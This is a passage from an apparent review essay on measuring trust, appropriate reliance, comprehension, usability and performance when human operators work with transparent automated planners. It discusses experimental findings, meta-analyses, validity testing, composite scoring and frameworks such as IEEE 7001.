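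Some of these statements have little to do with whether a planner gives good advice. Suppose an operator thinks the planner is usually wrong, but knows it well and sees nothing deceptive or underhanded in it. The statements about familiarity, deception and underhandedness would then score 7 each. If the other nine score 2 each, the average is 3.25, although the operator's opinion of the advice alone would score only 2. Familiarity also grows with practice, so the average could rise during an experiment even if the operator's opinion of the advice did not change.

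According to the expert review in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), Jian and colleagues tested single words when developing their trust scale, but the final scale consists of statements. They did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019) that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. This skew matters more for judging whether people trust a machine too much than for comparing two displays, since it may affect both displays equally.

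Researchers also often change the wording of the Jian scale. In the Army display experiment, for example, the item "I am wary of the system" became a statement about being wary of automation. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated measure.

McGrath and colleagues provide the best evidence in the scale's favour. In their first study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had performed well or badly. Trust was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher when the system had performed well. Trust scores also strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations. But participants only read about the systems, so the study did not measure actual reliance. The researchers also produced a three-item version, which is more practical for measuring trust repeatedly.

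A trust questionnaire cannot measure calibration on its own, because no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to a machine that is right 80% of the time. A researcher could instead ask operators how many of the planner's next 100 recommendations will be right. An operator who answers 90 when the true figure is 80 overestimates the planner's accuracy by 10 percentage points. This question measures a belief on which trust is based, not the attitude itself, but the researcher can compare the answer with the planner's actual accuracy.

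### Acceptance and appropriate reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of recommendations that an operator accepts, or its complement, the share that the operator overrides. In this invented example, the planner makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and two operators each accept 80:

| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 80 | 64 |
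| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 20 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Appropriate decisions | 100 | 68 |

A decision is appropriate if the operator accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. The second operator accepts 80% of both right and wrong advice, so these decisions don't depend on whether the advice is right, and signal detection scoring would give a sensitivity of zero. This operator would have made more appropriate decisions (80) by accepting everything, even though accepting advice as often as the planner is right may look like good calibration.

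Both operators might also say, correctly, that the planner is right 80% of the time. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities and performance, and say that an absence of misuse and disuse reflects it. The second operator's general opinion of the planner fits the first part of that description, but the operator misuses the planner 16 times and disuses it 16 times. This operator's trust does not vary with the quality of each recommendation.

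Acceptance rates can also overstate reliance, because an operator may accept a recommended vehicle that they would have chosen anyway. Researchers can check for this by asking for a choice before they reveal the advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, with 27 students who solved visual puzzles. When the AI disagreed with a student's first answer, those who had been least confident switched to its answer 82% of the time, and those who had been most confident did so 36% of the time. Reliance therefore depended on the students' confidence in themselves, which a questionnaire about the machine does not measure.

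The same students then saw an explanation of the AI's answer. Their accuracy had risen from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer alone, and it was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. A researcher who measured confidence alone might have concluded that only the explanations helped.

### Recovering from the machine's mistakes

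Cohen and colleagues' other two experiments compared kinds of support. One used puzzles, and the other used questions from the LSAT, a US law school admission test. A separate group of 20 people used each kind of support to answer ten questions, and the AI got six of the ten right. Agreement is the share of the AI's right answers that people chose, and recovery is the share of its wrong answers that people replaced with the right one.

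| Task and support | Agreement | Recovery | Correct overall | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 3.95 |
| Puzzles, probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 4.54 |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | not asked |
| LSAT, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |
| LSAT, expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
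| LSAT, probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |

SmarterArticles reported the two recovery rates for the puzzles. Twenty people faced four wrong answers each, so the rates amount to 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The differences across all four kinds of support were not significant (p = 0.055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, so one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

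People can correctly reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one, so a low recovery rate does not necessarily mean that they accepted the AI's answers uncritically. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, and people working without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. Counting rejections separately from recoveries would show whether people failed to doubt the AI or failed to solve the puzzle.

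The AI-written explanations worked much better on the LSAT questions. People who read them were the only group to beat the 60% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. This may be because both the question and the explanation were in words, so people could check one against the other. Cohen and colleagues caution that the two experiments also differed in the AI model and the quality of the explanations.

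The advantage in accuracy on the LSAT is clear, but the advantage in recovery is less clear. The paper reports the same test result for both measures, which suggests a copying error. The recovery rates correspond to 22, 38, 29 and 28 recoveries out of 80, and a simple test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.07.

In an earlier version of their paper, with "persuasion paradox" in its title, Cohen and colleagues called trust, confidence and perceived clarity poor predictors of team performance. The revised title and abstract drop both the phrase and the claim. The revision fits the results better, because on the LSAT the support that led to the best decisions also received the highest ratings. But trust did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment, even though accuracy on the LSAT differed by up to 25 points.

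### Transparent advice from more and less reliable machines

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* separates the effects of display and machine reliability on trust. Participants did much the same vehicle task as in the 2024 experiment, with 120 missions. The medium-transparency display showed the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle, and the high-transparency display also showed the conditions behind those scores. The Recommender was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions.

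Participants also judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate. To score a hit, they had to both accept correct advice and judge the information correctly, so the measure covers some understanding as well as reliance.

| Measure | Medium transparency | High transparency | 65% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 88% | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| Time for correct decisions | 18.0 s | 13.5 s | 17.2 s | 14.3 s |
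| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | No significant effect | No significant effect | 2.30 | 3.14 |

High transparency made people faster and more accurate and lowered their workload, but did not change their trust. Measuring only trust would have missed these benefits. Reliability had a large effect on trust. It also affected usability ratings more than the display did, even though the screen design was the same at both levels of reliability.

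The lack of change in trust makes sense because the Recommender was equally reliable with both displays. Participants also learned after every mission whether it had been right, so they could form an accurate general opinion of it with either display. The extra information helped them judge individual recommendations, but a single trust rating at the end could not measure this. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that high transparency improved the calibration of trust from mission to mission, but they did not measure trust that often, so their evidence is about appropriate reliance.

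With medium transparency, people scored fewer hits with the less reliable machine than with the more reliable one. With high transparency, this difference was no longer significant. High transparency therefore seems to have kept people from dismissing good advice just because the machine had often been wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues later described the benefit as helping people reject wrong advice, but transparency had no significant overall effect on whether they did so.

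People still failed to reject some wrong advice from the more reliable machine. Among people with the high-transparency display, those using the 90% reliable machine rejected 65% of its wrong advice, while those using the 65% reliable machine rejected 76%. This comparison is imprecise because the more reliable machine gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations.

The strong effect of reliability on trust may partly reflect the instructions, because the researchers had told one group that the Recommender was "highly reliable" and the other that it was "only reasonably reliable". The reliability percentages refer to missions on which the Recommender's information was accurate. Its advice was right more often, because it could miscalculate a vehicle's fuel use and still recommend the better vehicle. An operator might reasonably trust the advice more than the figures, but a statement such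 as "I trust the Recommender" does not distinguish them.

### When trust should fall

A truthful display of an unreliable machine should lower trust. Suppose operators work with two planners, one right 95% of the time and the other 60%, and initially believe each is right 80% of the time. A truthful display corrects both beliefs, raising the first to 95% and lowering the second to 60%. If the display shows only the planners' successes, operators come to believe that both are right 95% of the time.

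| | Belief about the better planner | Belief about the worse planner | Average belief | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 80% | 80% | 17.5 points |
| Truthful display | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 0 |
| Flattering display | 95% | 95% | 95% | 17.5 points |

A researcher who treated higher trust as a sign of transparency would choose a display that makes the machine look better than it is, even though it leaves operators as badly informed as before. Higher trust is good evidence for a display only if the researcher also knows that operators previously trusted the machine too little.

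This makes it hard to interpret the research on whether explanations increase trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20. They call it moderate in the abstract and weak in the main text. Weak is more accurate, since a correlation of that size accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Results also differed widely between studies. Given the variation they report, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4.

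The analysis measures how much people trusted the systems, but not whether that trust was warranted. If half of the systems had deserved more trust and the other half less, perfect explanations would have raised trust in the first half and lowered it in the second, and the average correlation could have been close to zero. The strength of the correlation therefore does not show whether explanations work. To find out, researchers would need to group the studies by how reliable each system was and how much people trusted it beforehand.

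### From disclosure to reliance

Transparency is supposed to improve decisions through a chain of effects. The display shows the machine's reasons, the operator understands them, the operator's trust comes to match the machine's reliability, and the operator relies on the machine when appropriate. Even if every step works fairly well, the first can have little effect on the last. If each step correlates at 0.5 with the next, and nothing else links them, disclosure will correlate at 0.25 with calibrated trust and only about 0.13 with appropriate reliance.

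The evidence is strongest for the first link, from disclosure to comprehension. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares review 100 studies of autonomous ships and conclude that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust. They add that greater transparency does not always produce calibrated trust. Their comparison between understanding and trust rests largely on an earlier review by Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf, *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust* (2025), which covers 25 studies of road vehicles and none of ships.

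Ranjan and colleagues found that explanations had a significant effect on understanding in every case, and a generally positive but not always significant effect on trust. The typical study had about 40 participants. If it split them into two equal groups, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a real effect on trust. Most of the studies also relied on questionnaires, so they may show only that people felt they understood the vehicle better. In the Army display experiment, Boyce and colleagues tested people's answers and found that more information did not reliably improve them.

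Researchers have tested the second link, from comprehension to calibrated trust, much less directly. A direct test has to measure participants' comprehension and compare their trust with the machine's reliability. The 2023 vehicle experiment came close, because participants had to say whether the Recommender's information was accurate, but it measured trust only once and on a scale with no correct answer.

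The third link is from trust to reliance. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, since workload, time and self-confidence also matter. A general tendency to trust machines can even be a misleading predictor of reliance. They cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high for complacency noticed 53% of an automated system's failures, while those who scored low noticed 19%. The swarm experiments did not measure trust, so they cannot test this link.

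Explanations can also change reliance without improving comprehension, by being persuasive. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a possible example from a study of people screening entries to a social impact competition. Recommendations alone improved their decisions. Adding an explanation made them follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions further.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. That gain would add about 4.6 points to overall accuracy, so explanations would reduce overall accuracy only if they lowered accuracy by more than 17 points when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy could therefore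 improve even if students corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes.

To find out which link has failed, a researcher can measure each step on the same decision. In the vehicle case, suppose the screen names the obsolete restriction and the planner's choice is wrong because of it. Before the operators decide, the researcher asks them why the planner chose the farther vehicle and how likely that choice is to be right. Four operators might respond as follows:

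| Operator | Names the restriction? | Estimated chance that the plan is right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks the note | No | 80% | Accepts |
| Reads it but assumes the planner knows better | Yes | 80% | Accepts |
| Doubts the plan but has no time to change it | Yes | 20% | Accepts |
| Doubts the plan and has time | Yes | 20% | Rejects |

The first three make the same mistake for different reasons. A more prominent note would help only the first. The second needs to learn that the planner does not receive intelligence reports, and the third needs a faster way to change the plan.

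## Whether the measures agree and can be combined

Comprehension can improve without performance improving, as when an operator learns why an automated planner is wrong but has no time to correct it. Researchers can find out how often measures diverge only from experiments that recorded several of them at once. Few did, so reviewers have mostly compared one outcome from some experiments with a different outcome from others. Explainability is rarely one of the outcomes, because researchers usually vary it instead of measuring it.

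### Seventeen studies, outcome by outcome

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments published between January 2000 and January 2021. To qualify, a study had to compare degrees of transparency in a safety-critical field and report situation awareness, workload or performance. Of 1,714 search results, 17 studies qualified. Their statistical reporting was too uneven for the team to calculate average effects, so the review compares the direction of the results. It groups the studies by what the operator had to do:

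| Operator's role | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to the machine's proposals | 6 | One study, with mixed results | No change | Better use of advice in three of four studies; response times mixed |
| Supervising and stepping in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower, higher in one study | Mostly better, worse in one experiment |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Better or unchanged | Mixed | Little evidence |

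No study found that transparency reduced situation awareness or made people less accurate in judging proposals. Workload rose in only two studies. In one of them, the rise came mainly from the questionnaire's item on physical demand, perhaps because people counted the extra reading as physical effort.

Only five of the 17 studies measured awareness, workload and performance together. In three of them, some aspect of performance improved while awareness stayed the same or rose and workload stayed the same or fell. In the fourth, where participants supervised a robot in a maze, workload rose but awareness and performance did not change. In the fifth, none of the three changed. The direct evidence that these outcomes improve together is therefore favourable but limited, and 12 of the 17 studies used students or other non-experts.

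The review did not cover trust or usability. The best outcome-by-outcome account of those is *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a report from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Bhaskara compared five studies and found no consistent pattern in either trust or usability.

Usability ratings can also diverge from the quality of people's decisions. In the RoboLeader convoy experiment, one of the three groups saw the reason for a route change but not its age. This group wrongly accepted the fewest recommendations, yet gave its display the lowest usability ratings. A designer who relied on the ratings would have rejected the display that best helped people avoid accepting bad advice.

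Two measures of performance can also diverge. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, adding the planner's reasoning raised acceptance of right advice from about 76% to 87% and rejection of wrong advice from about 55% to 67%. Adding uncertainty information as well raised acceptance of right advice only to 89%, but raised rejection of wrong advice to 81%. Trust rose on the questions about the planner's decisions but not on those about its information, which had been accurate throughout.

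### What counted as more transparency

Part of the inconsistency comes from the displays. Bhaskara sorted them into levels, but the levels had different contents:

| Study | Medium adds | High adds | Very high adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, choosing vehicle plans | Reasoning | Uncertainty | – |
| Stowers and colleagues, choosing vehicle plans | Reasoning | Predicted success of each plan | Uncertainty |
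| Selkowitz and colleagues, monitoring a robotic squad member | Reasoning | Predicted outcomes | Uncertainty |
| Wright and colleagues (2015), routing a squad | Reasoning | Predicted use of resources | – |
| Wright and colleagues (2016), routing a convoy | Reasoning | Age of the information | – |

"High transparency" can refer to a display that adds a forecast, a warning about uncertainty or the age of a report. Trust rose at the high level in both the Mercado and Selkowitz experiments, but that level added information about uncertainty in the first and predicted outcomes in the second. When Selkowitz and colleagues then added information about uncertainty, trust was no longer significantly higher than with the basic display, so the two experiments disagree about its effect on trust.

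A later journal review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft (2020) also covered five studies. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, it found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, possible evidence that it improves situation awareness, and a possible increase in workload, based on pupil size in one study. More information did not consistently produce better results.

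The format of the information matters too. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* attributes the faster decisions and lower workload it found to its use of icons and graphs, since many earlier experiments had used text. Two displays could therefore show the same facts but have opposite effects on response time.

Results look more consistent when one group repeats one kind of task. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) combined their group's experiments on uncrewed vehicles. Higher transparency was associated with more accurate use of advice, more trust, faster decisions and lower workload. This is good evidence for that task and style of display, but similar experiments can share the same weaknesses. The paper also reports two new experiments in which people could choose how much information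 to see. This choice did not improve their accuracy over a fixed display, but in the second experiment it raised their trust compared with the fixed low-transparency display.

### Averages and what they hide

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) calculated average effects in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. The figures below are from Short (2026), *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a master's thesis that Wickens co-supervised. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. "Reliance" here replaces the original term, "dependence".

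| Outcome | Overall | Routine work | When the machine failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Reliance | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that the meta-analysis also found a moderate benefit for speed and an improvement in situation awareness. So on average, more transparency went with better results on every outcome, if more trust and reliance count as better.

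The last column gives a reason to doubt that. Trust and reliance rose most when the machine failed, which is also when errors fell least. If these figures came from the same people, some may have been relying on a machine that had stopped working. But each average can come from a different set of experiments, so trust could rise on average in one set and errors fall in another, even if trust and accuracy moved in opposite directions whenever researchers measured both.

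A stricter selection of studies produced a less favourable result. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) reports that the Sargent meta-analysis covered 81 studies and did not specify a basis for comparing them. Rajabiyazdi included only randomised experiments that disclosed information about the automation and made one of several predefined comparisons. Of the 46 that qualified, 38 measured trust, 30 task performance, 24 workload and 12 situation awareness.

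Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* analysed the ten studies that allowed a comparison between displays with and without a single type of information, such as the machine's status. Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from them that transparency improves task performance on average, but with only ten studies, this does not show that transparency has no effect. Adding one type of information is also a smaller change than many of those in the larger meta-analysis, which may partly explain why their results differ. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias or pooled the results for the other outcomes.

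Even with a clear average, the effect of transparency in a new interface would be uncertain. Suppose the average effect on performance is 0.3, and true effects vary between systems with a standard deviation of 0.4. About 95% of systems would then have effects between −0.5 and 1.1, and transparency would harm performance in nearly a quarter of all systems. Rajabiyazdi uses this range, called a prediction interval, to assess what transparency would do in a new system, and concludes in the slides that there is little evidence that transparency generalises as a principle.

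The 46 experiments contain 104 outcome measurements, a little over two per experiment on average. A reviewer could therefore calculate the effects on trust and performance within each experiment that measured both, and see whether the two effects rise and fall together.

Patton and Wickens (2024) did something similar for trust and reliance, but examined changes in the machine's reliability instead of its transparency. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the results showed that people who trusted a machine more did not rely on it significantly more. Making a machine more reliable raised both trust and reliance, but the effect on trust was more than twice as large. Two measures can therefore change together between conditions and still be nearly unrelated between people. A designer comparing displays needs measures that agree between conditions, while a supervisor deciding which operators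 need more training needs measures that agree between people.

Comprehension and performance seem to be more closely related. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. The meta-analysis covers complex systems in general, so it does not show that transparency produces both awareness and performance.

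### How to test whether measures agree

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test of whether measures of the same quality agree more closely than measures of different qualities. A researcher measures at least two qualities, each by at least two methods, and compares all the correlations. Measures of the same quality should correlate well even when the methods differ (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with measures of another quality, even when the method is the same (discriminant validity).

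For example, a researcher could measure comprehension by asking operators how well they understand the planner and by scoring their answers to questions about it. For usability, the researcher could use a questionnaire and also record how quickly operators find a named item on the screen, with higher scores for faster searches. Here are two invented sets of results:

| Pair of measures | What they share | Sound measures | Misleading ratings |
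|---|---|---|---|
| Rated and tested comprehension | Quality | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Rated usability and search speed | Quality | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Rated comprehension and rated usability | Method | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Tested comprehension and search speed | Method | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Rated comprehension and search speed | Neither | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Tested comprehension and rated usability | Neither | 0.20 | 0.10 |

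In the first set, the highest correlations are between measures of the same quality. In the second, the two questionnaires correlate with each other but with little else, so both may mainly reflect how much people liked the system. A researcher who had used only questionnaires would conclude from the correlation of 0.70 that people understand interfaces they find easy to use, but the test results don't support that conclusion.

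The comparison that matters is between measures of one quality. Explainability and usability may be separate causes of transparency, in which case a low correlation between them is no fault. A low correlation between two measures of usability is a problem, unless the measures are simply imprecise. If the true correlation is 0.8 but a short test has a reliability of 0.5 and a questionnaire has one of 0.8, the expected correlation is

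0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.51

The test also needs many participants. In the 2020 swarm experiments, 28 people used each display. With a sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.29 to 0.80 for a correlation of 0.60 and about −0.08 to 0.61 for a correlation of 0.30. These intervals overlap too much to tell the two patterns apart with confidence.

None of the reviews describes a human-machine teaming experiment that carried out the full test, though some experiments contain parts of it. In a study of a joint helicopter and drone mission, transparency improved situation awareness when researchers measured it by freezing the task and asking questions, but not when people rated their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. The study did not measure a second quality by the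 same two methods, so it cannot show whether this explains the difference.

The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory used a wider range of methods in an experiment where 24 Army aviators worked with transparent and opaque displays. The researchers recorded workload ratings, performance, heart activity, pupil size and eye movements, and tested situation awareness with questions. Such a design could support the full test if it also measured situation awareness and trust by two methods each.

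The swarm data might already allow a small version of this analysis. Participants answered questions about the swarms and rated their own awareness. They also made choices and rated their ability to choose well, so the data cover two qualities, each measured by two methods. Combining the two groups would give 56 people, though the analysis would have to allow for differences between displays and universities.

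### Combining the factors into one score

A designer choosing between interfaces may want a single number for each. Suppose a researcher scores two interfaces for the vehicle planner from 0 to 100. One is a reasons panel that explains every choice in text, and the other is an icon map that is quicker to read but explains less.

| | Reasons panel | Icon map |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 85 | 55 |
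| Usability | 55 | 85 |
| Performance | 80 | 84 |
| Average with equal weights | 73.3 | 74.7 |
| Average if explainability counts double | 76.3 | 69.8 |
| Average if usability counts double | 68.8 | 77.3 |

The icon map wins narrowly with equal weights and clearly if usability counts double, but loses if explainability counts double. Equal weights are no more neutral than the others, because they assume that a point of usability is worth exactly as much as a point of explainability.

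The scale used for each measure affects how much that measure counts in the combined score, just as an explicit weight does. If the performance scores are percentages of correct decisions, 80 and 84 are four points apart. A researcher might reasonably decide that anything below 75% is useless and 90% is the best anyone could expect, and stretch that range to run from 0 to 100. The scores would then become 33 and 60, a gap of 27 points. With explainability counting double, the reasons panel's lead would shrink from 6.5 points to less than one.

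Averaging the scores can also count the same benefit twice. If people perform better because an interface is easier to use, both the usability and performance scores rise. High scores on some measures can also hide a low score on another. An interface could have a high average because it is quick and pleasant to use, even though operators have no idea why the planner makes its choices.

The alternative is a profile, which reports each factor separately with its margin of error. If one interface scores lower than another on every factor, a designer can reject it without choosing weights. When the factors conflict, as they do here, the profile shows the trade-off but doesn't settle the decision. Researchers should still state before the experiment which factor will take priority, something neither swarm team did.

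A designer can also set a minimum for each factor. The National Academies committee calls the scale a measure, and the level on it used as a reference point for judgement a metric. If the minimums are 60 for explainability, 60 for usability and 75 for performance, the reasons panel fails on usability and the icon map fails on explainability. A third interface that scores 65, 65 and 78 passes, although its average of 69.3 is the lowest of the three.

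Requiring a minimum score on each measure suits supervision well, because an operator who cannot find the reason for a plan gains little from a pleasant screen. However, the minimums need to be justified by the task, and they are sensitive to measurement error. If an interface's true scores are two points above each of three minimums, and the measured scores have independent errors with a standard error of four points, the interface will pass all three tests only about a third of the time. Collecting more data would be sensible when a score is close to a minimum.

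### How official frameworks handle it

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, favours something close to a profile. Its briefing for military testers, *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), divides measures into three groups. Capability is what the team can do before the test, interaction is how its members work together, and performance is the result. Each group applies to the human, the machine and the team as a whole.

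The briefing describes a rescue team in which a drone finds survivors, a ground robot carries them out and a medic treats them. A count of survivors treated would measure the outcome but not show whether the drone searched sensibly or the robot correctly interpreted the messages it received. Wojton and colleagues therefore argue that mission results alone cannot identify a team's weaknesses. A team might succeed in an easy test despite a communication fault that would matter in a harder one.

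The framework includes situation awareness, trust, mental models, reliance and usability, but its lists of measures don't include transparency or explainability. The closest items are the flow and accuracy of information within the team. Its definition of usability includes efficiency and error rates, so usability and performance overlap, as they do in the ISO definition.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 engineering standard for autonomous systems, deals directly with disclosure and grades transparency from 0 to 5, with separate scales for audiences such as users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, levels 1 and 2 cover documentation and training material. Level 3 requires a function that explains the system's latest action on request, and level 4 requires one that explains what the system would do in a hypothetical situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and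 adapts to the user's needs.

These levels are useful for writing a specification, because an assessor can check whether a planner has a button that answers "Why this vehicle?" The grade does not measure whether operators understand the answer or make better decisions with it. A higher grade does not necessarily mean better results, since the fullest displays in the experiments did not always produce the best results.

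A third standard, ANSI/HFES 400, rates how far the human-factors work on a system has progressed, from 1 to 9. The frameworks therefore cover different parts of the problem:

| Framework | What the interface discloses | What users understand | How the team performs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Defense Analyses | Partly, through information flow | Yes | Yes |
| IEEE 7001 | Yes | No | No |
| ANSI/HFES 400 | Not directly | Not directly | Not directly |

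A tester could build versions of an interface at different IEEE 7001 levels and compare them on the Institute's measures of understanding and performance.

Where a system is tested matters as much as which measures are used. The National Academies report describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists' accuracy under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The committee also wants user testing before any software update that affects how people interact with a system, including changes to its behaviour. An update to the vehicle planner could make operators' understanding of its choices out of date even if the screen stayed the same.
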